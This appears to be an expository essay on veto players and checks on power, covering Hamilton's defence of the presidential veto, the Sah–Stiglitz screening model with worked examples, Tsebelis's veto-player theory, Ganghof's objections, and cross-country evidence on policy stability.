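# Veto Players, Gridlock and the Costs of Constraining Powerful Actors

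## What checks on power do, and the two mistakes they trade off

Checks on power are rules and bodies that can stop, delay or alter what a powerful actor does. Examples include a court that strikes down a statute, a second chamber of parliament, a company's board of directors, and a law that makes a ministry publish a study before it builds a road. Defenders of checks value them as protection against tyranny, corruption and haste. Critics answer that they also produce gridlock, where a government cannot act even on problems that nearly everyone wants solved. Much of the modern research on this dispute uses the idea of a veto player, a decision-maker who must agree before a change can happen. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory around this idea to explain when political systems can change policy.

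A block of flats can illustrate how checks work. The residents employ a manager, who may spend up to £500 on repairs without asking anybody. Within that limit she has discretion, meaning the choice is hers. For anything more expensive, she must collect three quotes, which slows her down and may change what she buys, and then get the residents' treasurer to sign. The three-quote rule and the treasurer are both checks, but only the treasurer has a veto, the power to stop a proposal outright by withholding consent. If he refuses to sign for a new roof, the building keeps its old one. The old roof is the status quo, the arrangement that stays in force when there is no agreement to replace it.

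The treasurer can make two kinds of mistake. He may refuse to pay for a roof the building needs, which is a false block, or he may sign a contract that wastes the residents' money, which is a false pass. If he becomes stricter without getting better at judging quotes, he will make fewer false passes but more false blocks.

### Hamilton's bargain

Alexander Hamilton (1788) conceded this trade-off in *The Federalist 73* and then took a side. The essay appeared in a New York newspaper while the states were deciding whether to ratify the U.S. Constitution. It defended the clause that lets the president send a bill back to Congress, which can then enact it only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

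Hamilton saw the veto mainly as a means of self-defence, because without it a legislature could strip the president of his powers by successive resolutions. He also thought it would make bad laws less likely, whether they came from haste, inadvertence or design. When some opponents objected that one man is unlikely to be wiser than a whole legislature, Hamilton replied that the veto could help even if the president were no wiser, because legislatures sometimes err and the president's situation differs enough that the same passion or interest is unlikely to mislead both at once.

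Hamilton admitted that a veto can stop good laws as well as bad ones, but he wrote that the loss of a few good laws would be "amply compensated by the advantage of preventing a number of bad ones". One reason was that he thought American legislatures passed too many laws and changed them too often, so anything that kept the laws stable would do more good than harm. The other was that he expected presidents to use the veto too seldom. Even the British king, who had far more influence, had not refused a bill from Parliament for a considerable time. The two-thirds override was meant to encourage presidents to use the veto, since a president who was reluctant to kill a bill alone might be willing to return it for another vote.

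These are empirical claims, but Hamilton gave no figures to support them. His one working example was New York's council of revision, in which the governor sat with senior judges. He reported that it had vetoed bills freely and often with success, and that some of its fiercest opponents had come to admire it. A reader who believed that the laws changed too slowly could accept his whole argument for a second examiner and still reject the veto. Whether a veto does more good than harm depends on how many proposals are good, how much damage the bad ones do, and how well the person with the veto can tell them apart.

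### The screening model

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a model that includes each of those quantities. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) treats organisations as filters for projects. Everyone in an organisation makes errors of judgement, and its structure determines how those errors combine. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval from anybody is enough, much as an inventor whom one firm rejects can try another. Hierarchies therefore produce more false blocks, and polyarchies more false passes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to any number of reviewers, and to committees that act when a set number of members approve.

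Papers in this literature do not all use the statistical names for the two mistakes in the same way. Sah and Stiglitz call rejecting a good project a Type-I error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies the same model to panels of language models, but uses that name for accepting a bad project.

A series of vetoes is a hierarchy in this sense. Suppose that a share p of all proposals is good, and that each good proposal brings a gain G if it goes ahead. The rest are bad, and each does harm H. A proposal that anyone blocks is worth zero. There are n checks, and each of them passes a good proposal with probability g and a bad one with probability b, where g is larger than b. If the checks judge independently, the chance that a good proposal survives all of them is g multiplied by itself n times, or g^n, and for a bad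 proposal it is b^n. The expected value per proposal is then

p·g^n·G − (1−p)·b^n·H

Each extra check shrinks both the harm and the gain. The harm shrinks faster because b is smaller than g, but the gain may have been much larger to begin with.

In this example, 60 of 100 proposals are good (p = 0.6), and G and H both equal 1. Each check passes 90% of good proposals (g = 0.9) and half of bad ones (b = 0.5). With no checks, every proposal passes and the net gain is 60 − 40 = 20, or 0.20 per proposal. One check stops 6 good proposals and 20 bad ones, which raises the net gain to 54 − 20 = 34. The table shows the results for up to six checks, and its last column repeats the calculation for bad proposals that do five times as much harm.

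| Number of checks | Good proposals stopped | Bad proposals let through | Value when H = 1 | Value when H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.200 | −1.400 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 0.340 | −0.460 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 25.0% | 0.386 | −0.014 |
| 3 | 27.1% | 12.5% | 0.387 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 34.4% | 6.3% | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 3.1% | 0.342 | 0.292 |
| 6 | 46.9% | 1.6% | 0.313 | 0.288 |

With H = 1, three checks are best, though they hardly beat two. With H = 5 the best number is five.

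One can find these answers without filling in a table. Another check is worth adding as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the gain it destroys. The third check acts only on proposals that have survived two others. It throws away good proposals worth 0.0486 and prevents harm worth 0.05, so it just pays. A fourth would throw away 0.0437 to prevent 0.025. Sah and Stiglitz also derive a formula for the best number of levels. If reviews cost nothing, it comes to

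n = ln(β · ln b / ln g) / ln(g / b), where β = (1−p)H / (pG)

β compares the total potential harm with the total potential gain. In the example, β is 0.67 and the formula gives 2.5, so the choice is between two and three. If H = 5, the formula gives 5.3.

### How many checks, and how good

Even the right number of checks can block many good proposals. When H = 5, the best arrangement blocks 41% of them. Someone who looked only at those blocked proposals would wrongly conclude that the system had far too many checks, although the same 41% would be a fair complaint if H were 1. To judge whether a system has too many checks, we also have to estimate the harm they prevented, which is much harder to see because it never happened.

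How well each check separates good proposals from bad ones matters at least as much as the number of checks. If g falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and everything else stays the same, with H = 1 again, a check passes 60% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones. Adding one such check lowers the value from 0.20, the value with no checks, to 0.16. If g is instead 0.9 and b falls to 0.2, two checks yield 0.47, more than any number of the original checks could.

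The gap widens when the harm is large. With H = 5, five of the original checks yield 0.292 and three of the sharper ones yield 0.421. If g is 0.7 and b is 0.5, the best option is six checks, which together block 88% of good proposals and leave a value of 0.039. When stakes are high and judgement is poor, the best system stops nearly everything and is only slightly better than the alternatives.

The same calculation applies to Hamilton's timid president. Suppose he vetoes only glaring cases, 1% of good bills and 20% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 bills, 600 of them good, he stops 6 good ones and 80 bad ones, which is close to Hamilton's "a few" good laws against "a number" of bad ones. The average value per bill rises from 0.20 to 0.274. The veto does net harm only if more than about 95% of bills are good. For the stricter check in the table, that threshold is five in six. Hamilton's argument therefore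 depended less on his low opinion of legislatures than on his expectation that presidents would be cautious, at least if good and bad laws matter equally.

Requiring unanimity is also an inefficient way to use several judges. If the same five checks form a committee that needs only four approvals, a good proposal gets through 92% of the time instead of 59%, and a bad one 19% of the time instead of 3%. With H = 1, the value is 0.476, against 0.342 when all five must agree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) credits Christensen and Knudsen with showing in 2010 that such intermediate structures can reach combinations of errors that neither a pure hierarchy nor a pure polyarchy can, though they require consulting more people. The two-thirds override works similarly, since it lets a large enough majority outvote one objector.

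These calculations use invented numbers, and real organisations might not behave like strings of independent filters. Csaszar (2012) ran the first large test in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*. He sorted 609 American mutual funds into those with one manager, those whose several managers each bought shares independently, and those whose managers had to agree, and he followed 153,457 decisions to buy between late 2004 and early 2007. He could also see which shares a fund had recently held and could have bought but did not, so he could count missed winners as well as bad purchases. The funds with independent managers bought about 26 different shares a quarter on average, against 16 where managers had to agree. They missed fewer good shares and bought more bad ones, as Sah and Stiglitz predict.

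The differences were small compared with other influences on share prices, and the two kinds of error offset each other so closely that returns did not differ. Funds were not randomly assigned to structures, only 52 fell into the independent group, and where a fund's description did not explain how its co-managers decided, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree. He reasonably argues that the stock market is about the hardest place to find such an effect, because prices are so nearly random. The study is good evidence that the trade-off runs in the predicted direction, but it does not show how large the trade-off would be in a legislature or a regulatory agency.

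### What the model leaves out

Checking takes time and money, which the calculations above leave out. The third check in the example improves the result by only 0.0014 per proposal, and it has to examine 59% of all proposals. If each examination costs more than about a quarter of one per cent of a good proposal's value, two checks are better than three. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy is the slowest of their structures because its reviews happen one after another. If the delay from each check takes 0.05 off the value of every proposal that goes ahead, the best number of checks again falls from three to two.

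A larger omission is that the formula assigns zero to a blocked proposal, which assumes that things get no worse when nothing changes. Hamilton reasoned in roughly this way when he praised institutions that keep things as they are. But the status quo may be doing harm. Suppose that each good proposal that fails leaves in place a harm as large as the gain it would have brought. The loss from blocking it is then 2 instead of 1, and with the other numbers unchanged, the best number of checks drops from three to one. People who seem to disagree about how many vetoes a government should face often disagree about whether it is safe to leave things as they are.

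Multiplying the probabilities also requires checks that err independently. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) state this assumption in a footnote in the discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. Two reviewers who went to the same schools and read the same briefing tend to miss the same things. Li and Hai model this by giving each reviewer a score that combines a component common to all reviewers with an individual one, where ρ is the share of the variation that is common. When ρ is above zero, bad proposals survive unanimous review with probability greater than b^n. As ρ approaches 1, any fixed number of checks behaves like a single check.

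In the example, three independent checks let through 12.5% of bad proposals. With ρ at 0.6, they let through about 28%, more than two independent checks would. Correlated checks also block fewer good proposals, because they tend to approve those together too. Correlation therefore reduces the effect of each additional check on both good and bad proposals, rather than making review harmful.

Li and Hai then measured ρ using 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, including fact-checking and code review. When they put the same question to the same model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three answers was hardly better than a single answer. For pairs of openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. These figures describe one set of models on four benchmarks, and Li and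 Hai could not estimate a correlation for models that approved or rejected nearly everything. Human institutions may do better or worse. Still, the result helps quantify Hamilton's remark that a second examination helps most when the examiners' situations differ.

The probabilities g and b may also change with the number of checks, because reviewers may adjust how strict they are. Sah and Stiglitz allowed for this in their 1985 paper. A reviewer in a hierarchy can approve more projects, knowing that someone else will look again, so adding a check may weaken the existing ones. A firm in a polyarchy sets a higher bar, because it knows that no one will review its decision and that some of the projects it sees have already been rejected elsewhere. These adjustments can overturn the result for fixed reviewers, which is that a poorer mix of projects favours the hierarchy. In the case that Sah and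 Stiglitz solved with adjusting reviewers, where gains and losses were equal, the polyarchy earned more whenever fewer than half of the projects were good.

Proposers also adjust to checks. Hamilton thought that a veto would have much of its effect without being used, because people with bad designs would not bring them forward if they expected opposition they could not control. If the prospect of a veto raises the share of good proposals from 0.6 to 0.8, one check is enough where three were best before, although it must stay in place for the deterrence to last. A small number of recorded vetoes therefore does not prove that the veto has no effect. But Sah and Stiglitz note that people have less reason to invent projects when a hierarchy is likely to reject them, so some good proposals will never be made, and counts of false blocks will miss them. An actor who meets a veto may also look for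 a route that the veto does not cover.

Finally, Sah and Stiglitz explicitly assume that the members of an organisation share objectives and differ only in judgement. But the treasurer in the block of flats may live on the ground floor and see no reason to pay for a roof. His refusal is then no evidence about whether the roof is a good idea. In the example, adding a fourth check that passes half of all proposals regardless of merit cuts the value of the other three from 0.387 to 0.194. Such a check could help only if the existing system did net harm, and in that case banning all proposals would be better still. In politics, people with vetoes usually have interests of their own, and they can understand a proposal and still not want it. Tsebelis's theory starts with decision-makers of this kind.

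## Tsebelis's theory of veto players

In Tsebelis's theory, each person or group with a veto has a favourite policy and accepts a proposal only if it is closer to that favourite than the status quo is. The favourites and the status quo therefore determine which changes could pass. The theory predicts how far a political system can move from its present policies, but not whether the move would be wise.

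Tsebelis (1995) offered the theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* as a way to compare countries that political scientists had been sorting by one label at a time, such as presidential or parliamentary, or two-party or multiparty. The United States and Denmark differ on nearly every such label, so it is hard to tell which difference causes what. Tsebelis instead asked who has to agree before a policy changes, and how far apart their positions are. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) added rules for special majorities and for the order in which players move. The book-length version, *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002), also tests the theory on laws, budgets and the European Union.

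Tsebelis uses the term institutional veto players for those established by the constitution, such as the American president and the two houses of Congress. He calls the parties in a governing coalition partisan veto players, because each can usually stop a bill by threatening to leave the government. He does not count bodies that can only delay a bill. The British House of Lords is a check but not a veto player, because the House of Commons can eventually overrule it.

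### The winset and the core

Suppose a country spends £10 billion a year on a housing subsidy, and two parties must both agree before the figure changes. Party A would like to spend £4 billion and party B £6 billion. Each cares only about how far the figure is from its ideal, whether above or below. A would accept any figure below £10 billion, even zero, because zero is £4 billion from its ideal and the current figure is £6 billion from it. B would accept anything between £2 billion and £10 billion, since both of those figures are £4 billion from its ideal.

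Both parties therefore prefer anything between 2 and 10 to the present subsidy. Tsebelis calls this set of policies the winset of the status quo. When all the players want to move policy in the same direction, the player whose ideal is nearest the status quo sets the limit. If that ideal is m and the status quo is q, the winset lies between 2m − q and q. Here the lower end is 2 × 6 − 10 = 2.

Suppose a third party, C, joins the coalition and also gets a veto. If C wants to spend £5 billion, it would accept anything between £0 and £10 billion, which includes everything A and B could agree on, so its veto changes nothing. If C wants to spend £9 billion, it would accept only sums between £8 billion and £10 billion, and the winset shrinks to that range.

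If the subsidy stands at 5 and only A and B have vetoes, nothing can pass, because A would accept only a cut and B only an increase. The same is true of any figure from 4 to 6. This range is the core, the set of policies that nobody can replace because every change would make at least one required player worse off. If C, at 9, also has a veto, the core runs from 4 to 9. In 1987 Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller analysed the American constitution by calculating its core, and Tsebelis credits them with the first coherent treatment of most of the questions he takes up.

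The winset contains many possible subsidies, and the one that replaces the old subsidy depends on who makes the proposal. An agenda setter makes an offer that the other players can only accept or reject. If A is the agenda setter, it proposes 4, and B agrees because 4 is closer to 6 than 10 is. If B proposes, the result is 6. With C at 9, A can get no lower than 8, assuming that an indifferent player accepts.

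| Players who must agree | Subsidy now | Winset | Result if A proposes | Result if B proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4), B (6) | 10 | 2 to 10 | 4 | 6 |
| A (4), B (6), C (5) | 10 | 2 to 10 | 4 | 6 |
| A (4), B (6), C (9) | 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 | 8 |
| A (4), B (6) | 5 | empty | 5 | 5 |

In the third row, it makes no difference whether A or B proposes. Tsebelis argues more generally that the harder the status quo is to change, the less it matters who controls the agenda.

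Most legislation settles several questions at once. If there are two, such as the subsidy and the defence budget, each player's ideal is a point on a plane. Tsebelis assumes Euclidean preferences, meaning that players judge a policy by its straight-line distance from their ideal and give both questions equal weight. A player is then indifferent between all the points on a circle around the ideal. The circle through the status quo encloses everything that player prefers to it, and the winset is the area where the circles of all the required players overlap. With three individual players, the core is the triangle with their ideals at its corners, since any step from a point inside it takes policy further from at least one corner.

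Adding a second issue can break a deadlock on the first. Suppose that the subsidy stands at 5, where A and B cannot agree to change it, and that both parties would like to abolish a £5 billion tax relief for landlords. A can offer to end the relief and cut the subsidy to 4. That package is 2 away from B's ideal, while the status quo is about 5.1 away, so B accepts a subsidy cut that it would have refused if A had offered it alone.

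### Number and distance

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, the set of alternatives that could pass, because any policy that four players all accept is also accepted by any three of them. Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure policy stability, his term for the difficulty of moving policy far from where it is. A small winset rules out large changes, and the changes that remain may be too small to be worth the effort of passing a law.

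But a new veto player may have no effect, as with C when its ideal was at 5. Tsebelis says in such cases that the other players absorb the new one, so a country with five formal veto players can behave as if it had two. This is a major difference from the screening model of Sah and Stiglitz, in which every additional reviewer rejects some proposals that the others would have passed.

The 1995 article applied absorption only to players with the same political make-up, such as two chambers with identical majorities. Tsebelis later proved a more general rule using the Pareto set, the set of policies from which no move can please one player without displeasing another. For individual players with Euclidean preferences, this set is the range between the outermost ideal points on a line, or the smallest convex shape containing all the ideal points on a plane. The existing players absorb any new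 player whose ideal point lies inside the set.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a newcomer, D, lies inside the existing players' Pareto set but makes a difference. Then all the existing players prefer some policy X to the status quo, and D does not. Everyone who prefers X has an ideal on X's side of the line that runs halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the path joining them. All the existing players are therefore on that side, and so is their whole Pareto set. D is not on that side, so D cannot be inside the Pareto set.

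This also explains why distance matters. Suppose B's ideal moves from 6 to 9, further from A. The old position lies between A and the new one, so A and the new B would absorb a player at 6, who would accept any change they both accept. The winset can therefore only shrink or stay the same, and here it shrinks from 2–10 to 8–10. If A moves instead, from 4 to 0, the winset stays the same because B still sets the limit. The core, however, grows from £2 billion wide to £6 billion wide, so more starting points are impossible to change.

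Tsebelis expects stability in countries with many veto players, because large changes are impossible when those players are far apart in their preferences. In countries with few veto players, he allows for either stability or instability, because even a single ruler who is free to change everything may be content with things as they are.

### When a veto player is a group

The 435 members of the House of Representatives do not share one ideal point. When policy has two dimensions, majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and a group that votes by majority usually has no core. Tsebelis therefore borrows the yolk from the mathematics of voting. A median line divides a group so that a majority lies on it or to one side, and a majority lies on it or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and it marks the middle of the group.

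If r is the radius of the yolk and d is the distance from its centre to the status quo, any policy that a majority prefers to the status quo must lie within d + 2r of the centre. For a single voter whose ideal point was the centre, the limit would be d. The extra 2r arises because different majorities can form. If a majority prefers X, its members lie on X's side of the line halfway between X and the status quo, so a parallel dividing line must lie on the halfway line or further in X's direction. Every dividing line passes within r of the centre, so the halfway line can lie at most r beyond the centre in that direction. X is the reflection of the status quo in the halfway line, so it can be at most 2r further from the centre than the status quo is.

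This is only an outer limit, and the real winset may be much smaller. The yolk also tends to shrink as a group gains members with distinct positions, so Tsebelis can treat a large parliament as roughly a single actor at its centre.

A party whose members hold scattered positions generally has a larger yolk and leaves more room for change. If the House, the Senate and the president were three individuals, they could not alter a status quo inside the triangle formed by their preferred policies. Because two of them are groups, small changes may still get through. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while modest measures later passed. He distinguishes cohesion, meaning how close members' views are before they discuss a bill, from discipline, the leaders' ability to control their votes. If a party fixes its position by an internal vote before coalition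 talks, it acts like an individual, with r equal to zero, and becomes harder to move.

A higher voting threshold also shrinks the winset. Suppose that five committee members replace party B, and that they want to spend 5, 5.5, 6, 8 and 9 on the subsidy, which again stands at 10. If three votes are enough, the committee behaves like its middle member and can accept anything between 2 and 10. If it needs four votes, the member at 8 has to agree, so the range is 6 to 10. Under unanimity it is 8 to 10. If the subsidy started at 7, the committee could still cut it by three votes to two, but under the four-vote rule it could not change it.

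Tsebelis concludes that a more united group can change more under special majorities, the opposite of unity's effect under simple majority. For example, if the two highest members wanted 6.5 and 7 instead of 8 and 9, the four-vote rule would allow anything between 3 and 10.

Tsebelis argues that special majorities are more common in practice than in constitutions. The U.S. Senate formally passes bills by simple majority, but a senator can hold up a bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called the filibuster. From 1975, ending a filibuster took 60 votes, three-fifths of the Senate, so 41 senators could block a bill. (Tsebelis writes 40, but the other 60 could then end the debate.) When he wrote, no minority party since 1979 had held fewer than 40 seats, so he concluded that every significant bill needed some support from both parties.

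Tsebelis's argument about the filibuster also helps him explain a finding that is awkward for his theory. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. If the filibuster makes the parties share power all the time, as Tsebelis argues, divided government changes less than one might expect.

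Absences can have a similar effect. The European Parliament sometimes needs a majority of all its members, which is two-thirds of those present if a quarter are away and three-quarters if a third are away. Its leaders therefore concentrated floor votes on Wednesdays. A party that opposes every possible government also raises the share of the other parties needed for a majority. In a parliament of six equal parties, a majority takes four, so if one party always votes no, four of the remaining five must agree.

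### Counting players and setting the agenda

To count veto players, Tsebelis first lists the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires. If the same coalition always controls one of them, he replaces the institution with the parties in that coalition. He then removes every player that the others absorb.

Counting an institution's parties as veto players, instead of the institution itself, can change the result considerably. A parliament of five equal parties in which any three can pass a law is one veto player. If three of them form a stable coalition and always vote together, all three become veto players and fewer changes are possible. The opposite happened in the European Union after the Single European Act of 1987, when majority voting replaced the custom of unanimity among governments.

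France is an example of absorption. Its president can refuse to sign government ordinances but cannot veto parliament's laws. When François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority passed the same measures as laws. A president who belonged to the majority would probably have signed them, so his veto would have made no difference. In Germany the governing coalition normally had two parties, and the Bundesrat, the upper house, became a third veto player whenever the opposition controlled it.

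Tsebelis also sorts political systems by who sets the agenda. In presidential systems, the legislature writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it, so Tsebelis argues that legislatures have more influence over laws in these systems. In parliamentary systems, the government writes most bills, and it keeps amendments small by controlling the timetable and threatening to resign and force an election. By this account, the names of the two systems are misleading about who controls legislation.

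Referendums can change both the agenda setter and the number of vetoes. A president who can put any question to the voters can bypass every other veto player, as long as a majority of voters prefer the proposal to the status quo. But the president has to judge voters' views correctly, and Charles de Gaulle lost the referendum he called in 1969.

### Stability without praise or blame

Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good. People will want a system that protects the status quo if they like it, and one that can change it quickly if they don't. He gives the French monarchy before 1789 and South Africa under minority rule as cases where the ability to act decisively was desirable, and established civil rights as a case for stability. Economists often praise governments that cannot change the rules once firms have invested, while political scientists often praise governments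 that can respond to new problems. He thinks one set of institutions cannot do both. He adds that Americans who admire their constitution have no reason to blame Congress and the president for doing little, since its design favours stability.

In the 1995 article, Tsebelis himself notes a limit to his neutrality. When the players fail to agree, the old policy may not continue. A budget can expire, or an economic shock can turn a tolerable policy into a harmful one. He writes that decisiveness is needed when the default is some other, detrimental outcome. This is the problem with the screening model's assumption that a blocked proposal does no harm, and we cannot tell from his neutrality how often that assumption holds.

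Tsebelis makes firmer predictions about the side effects of stability. A court that interprets a statute can choose any reading inside the core without lawmakers overruling it. If A and B are the only veto players, a court could rule that the subsidy law requires £5.5 billion and the ruling would stand, but A and B would pass a new law if the court chose £7 billion. If C, at £9 billion, is also a veto player, the court could choose anything from £4 billion to £9 billion. But a court that can strike down laws under the constitution becomes a veto player itself.

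Officials gain similar freedom when lawmakers disagree. Lawmakers can try to prevent this by writing detailed procedures into law, but if they agree on little, they may manage only a vague text that gives officials more discretion. A coalition government may also fall if its members cannot agree on how to respond to a crisis. A presidential system cannot replace its government as easily, so Tsebelis expects the regime itself to be at risk, including from a military takeover.

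### Ganghof's objections

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) calls it plain common sense that people use vetoes to protect their interests, but he questions what the theory adds. Tsebelis's results depend on players giving equal weight to every question and making no side payments. If A cared only about the subsidy and B only about the landlords' tax relief, each could let the other have its way, and adding veto players need not make agreement harder.

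In a note to the 2002 book, Tsebelis explicitly excludes from his theory bargains such as a party accepting a bad subsidy deal now in return for a promise on schools later. He does not deny that such deals happen, but says that almost any outcome becomes possible once a theory allows them. This explains why he needs to exclude them, but not how often politicians make them.

Ganghof also questions who counts as a veto player. Suppose A governs without a majority and needs votes from B, an opposition party, to cut the subsidy from 10. Tsebelis usually doesn't count the opposition as a veto player, because he expects a minority government to occupy the centre and control the agenda. A proposes 4, and B agrees because it prefers 4 to 10. But B may lose votes if it helps the government look effective. Ganghof captures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal that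 a party will accept, divided by the distance of the status quo from that ideal. Tsebelis in effect sets the ratio at one. If B's ratio is 0.25, it will accept only figures between 5 and 7, so the opposition constrains the government and A has to offer 5.

A junior coalition partner may have a ratio above one, because it will accept a policy slightly worse than the status quo to stay in office. Two players with the same formal veto can therefore behave very differently, which a count that treats all vetoes alike will miss. In Australia's Senate, small parties that had no chance of governing usually held the deciding votes, and Ganghof thinks they had little reason to obstruct the government. The main opposition party would have had more reason to do so.

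Courts are another difficult case. Tsebelis expects other players to absorb most constitutional judges, since politicians appoint judges whose views they know. Ganghof answers that politicians and judges can share a goal and still want different policies. For example, German parties and judges both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties also had to consider budgets and elections and nearly always preferred some unequal treatment. The constitutional court faced no such pressures and became a crucial veto player in tax policy.

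Measuring what players want may be the hardest problem. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, many other countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand, where Labour governments were in power. Tsebelis argued that single-party governments could adapt quickly, and that once they had decided to cut taxes, their politics did not matter. Ganghof asks why left-wing parties wanted the cuts. He thinks finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve. If so, coalition partners in the same country may have changed their minds too, and the number of veto players would have mattered less. He also points out that Australia had a second veto player, because its Senate can reject tax bills.

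A researcher who can choose the veto players and their preferences after seeing the outcome can explain almost anything. Ganghof's example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of British pension reform, in which a powerful government made concessions the theory would not predict. Bonoli then divided the government into several players, which made the theory fit. Tsebelis's own counting is similarly flexible. The 1995 article treated the American institutions as a single veto player after the 1992 election, at least on some issues, and reported that Clinton had eliminated deadlock. The 2000 paper described the same institutions as three players with close but not identical preferences, and used the failure of Clinton's health plan to illustrate how little they could change.

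Tsebelis had anticipated some of these criticisms. He acknowledged in 1995 that armies, interest groups and powerful committee chairs can act as veto players, and said that studies of a single case should identify all of them. For comparisons between countries, he counted only parties and institutions, assuming that the other differences would cancel out over many issues and long periods. He defended counting every party in a coalition, even those whose votes the government did not need, because ignoring a partner can break up the government. However, the 2000 paper allows an exception for a party that dislikes a policy but would not risk a crisis over it. An observer might have trouble identifying such a party before the vote.

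The same paper concedes that the status quo is sometimes hard to locate in advance. A new law on safety at work may change several older laws at once, so what counts as the status quo depends on what the new law contains. Tsebelis says that one can explain such cases afterwards and can still make predictions on average, across all the possible positions of the status quo. That is a reasonable answer for a study of many laws in many countries, but it helps much less with a single bill.

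Ganghof doubts that even the larger studies can refute the theory. In his study of labour laws, Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' ratings of parties from left to right, which are a poor guide to what each party wanted from a particular law. If the test had failed, Ganghof suggests, most readers would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory. He therefore thinks it may be better to treat the theory as a coherent framework, from which researchers can derive testable claims only by adding assumptions about what the players want.

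## Evidence that more veto players mean less policy change

Researchers usually test Tsebelis's theory by comparing countries to see whether policy changed less where veto players were more numerous or more divided. Most published tests support the theory, but they are less conclusive than their number suggests, because many cover the same small group of rich democracies and infer what parties wanted from rough ratings.

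### Labour laws and tax cuts

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, counted significant laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, using an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Governments whose veto players had more distant policy positions issued fewer of these laws and decrees. This remained true after he controlled for how long each government lasted, since longer-lived governments have more opportunity to change the law, and for how far each differed from the one before, since governments that replace their opponents have more reason to change it.

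The effect was modest. Ganghof notes that the most divided government produced about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is also no longer statistically significant if four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, are excluded. Three of the four stayed in office for a very long time.

Comparing averages tests only part of the theory, because Tsebelis expects single-party governments to make large changes in some cases and none in others. If three divided coalitions pass 0, 1 and 1 labour laws and three single-party governments pass 0, 1 and 8, both the higher average and the wider spread of the second group fit the theory. Tsebelis accounted for this in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, a study of constitutional amendments in democratic countries. He used a statistical model that lets the spread vary, because an easily amended constitution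 is necessary for significant amendments but does not guarantee them. The results were consistent with his expectations.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher, 2009) examined labour-market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and concluded that veto players limit how far ministers can move policy towards their own party's goals. But *No Irish Need Apply* (2010) examined significant domestic laws in Ireland between 1949 and 2000 and found that the country's parties and institutions fit the theory badly.

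Comparisons within one country hold constant much of what differs between nations. Tsebelis cites Kathleen Bawn's study of German budgets. When the Social Democrats joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats in 1966, spending on the programmes they favoured rose significantly. In 1969 they gained power as the leading party in a new coalition, but they now needed the agreement of the Free Democrats, who wanted lower spending, and spending on those programmes stayed where it was.

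Tax rates allow a different kind of comparison because many governments faced the same pressure at once. The American tax cuts of 1986 gave owners of capital a reason to move it to the United States. Hallerberg and Basinger (1996), in *Why Did All but Two OECD Countries Initiate Tax Reform*, looked at corporate and top income tax rates between 1986 and 1990 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They concluded that capital was mobile enough to force governments to respond, but that governments needing other players' approval made smaller cuts because they had to compromise.

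In the version of this test that Ganghof examined, Hallerberg and Basinger only separated countries with one veto player from countries with more, which treats a coalition of close allies like a coalition of rivals. Ganghof also cites his own research for his view that coalition partners had come to want similar cuts. Hallerberg and Basinger did not directly observe what each party wanted, so their results cannot settle this disagreement.

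They did point out that slow reform might have an advantage. Some scholars feared that countries would keep undercutting one another's taxes on capital until they fell to zero. A country with many veto players may be unable to join in the tax cutting, at least for a while.

### Deficits and inflation

Research on deficits and inflation comes closer to showing whether vetoes block the wrong things. Economists including Nouriel Roubini and Jeffrey Sachs linked governments of many parties to larger deficits. Each party protects the programmes its own voters like, while all taxpayers bear the cost, so no party wants to make the first cut. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and all end up worse off. On this view, more veto players mean worse public finances, whereas Tsebelis predicts that public finances will stay much as they were.

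The two theories disagree about countries with many veto players and initially low deficits, such as Switzerland. Tsebelis reports that Robert Franzese, in his 1996 doctoral thesis on budget deficits in advanced industrial countries, found that countries with many veto players kept their existing pattern. Italy, with high debt, continued to run high deficits, and Switzerland, with low debt, continued to run low ones. Countries with single-party governments could have high or low deficits regardless of their debt.

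Treisman (2000), in *Decentralization and Inflation*, found the same pattern in average inflation rates for 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. He treated federal government, in which states or provinces hold power, as a source of additional veto players. Economists had reasons to expect that federalism would lower inflation, by making a promise of strict monetary policy harder to break, or raise it, by making spending harder to control. Treisman found no clear relationship between decentralisation and the level of inflation, but the relative inflation rates of politically decentralised countries changed less over time.

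An invented example shows how a strong effect on change can leave no trace in the averages.

| Country | Inflation in the 1970s | Inflation in the 1980s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, strict | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Federal, lax | 24% | 23% | 1 point |
| Unitary, once strict | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
| Unitary, once lax | 24% | 12% | 12 points |

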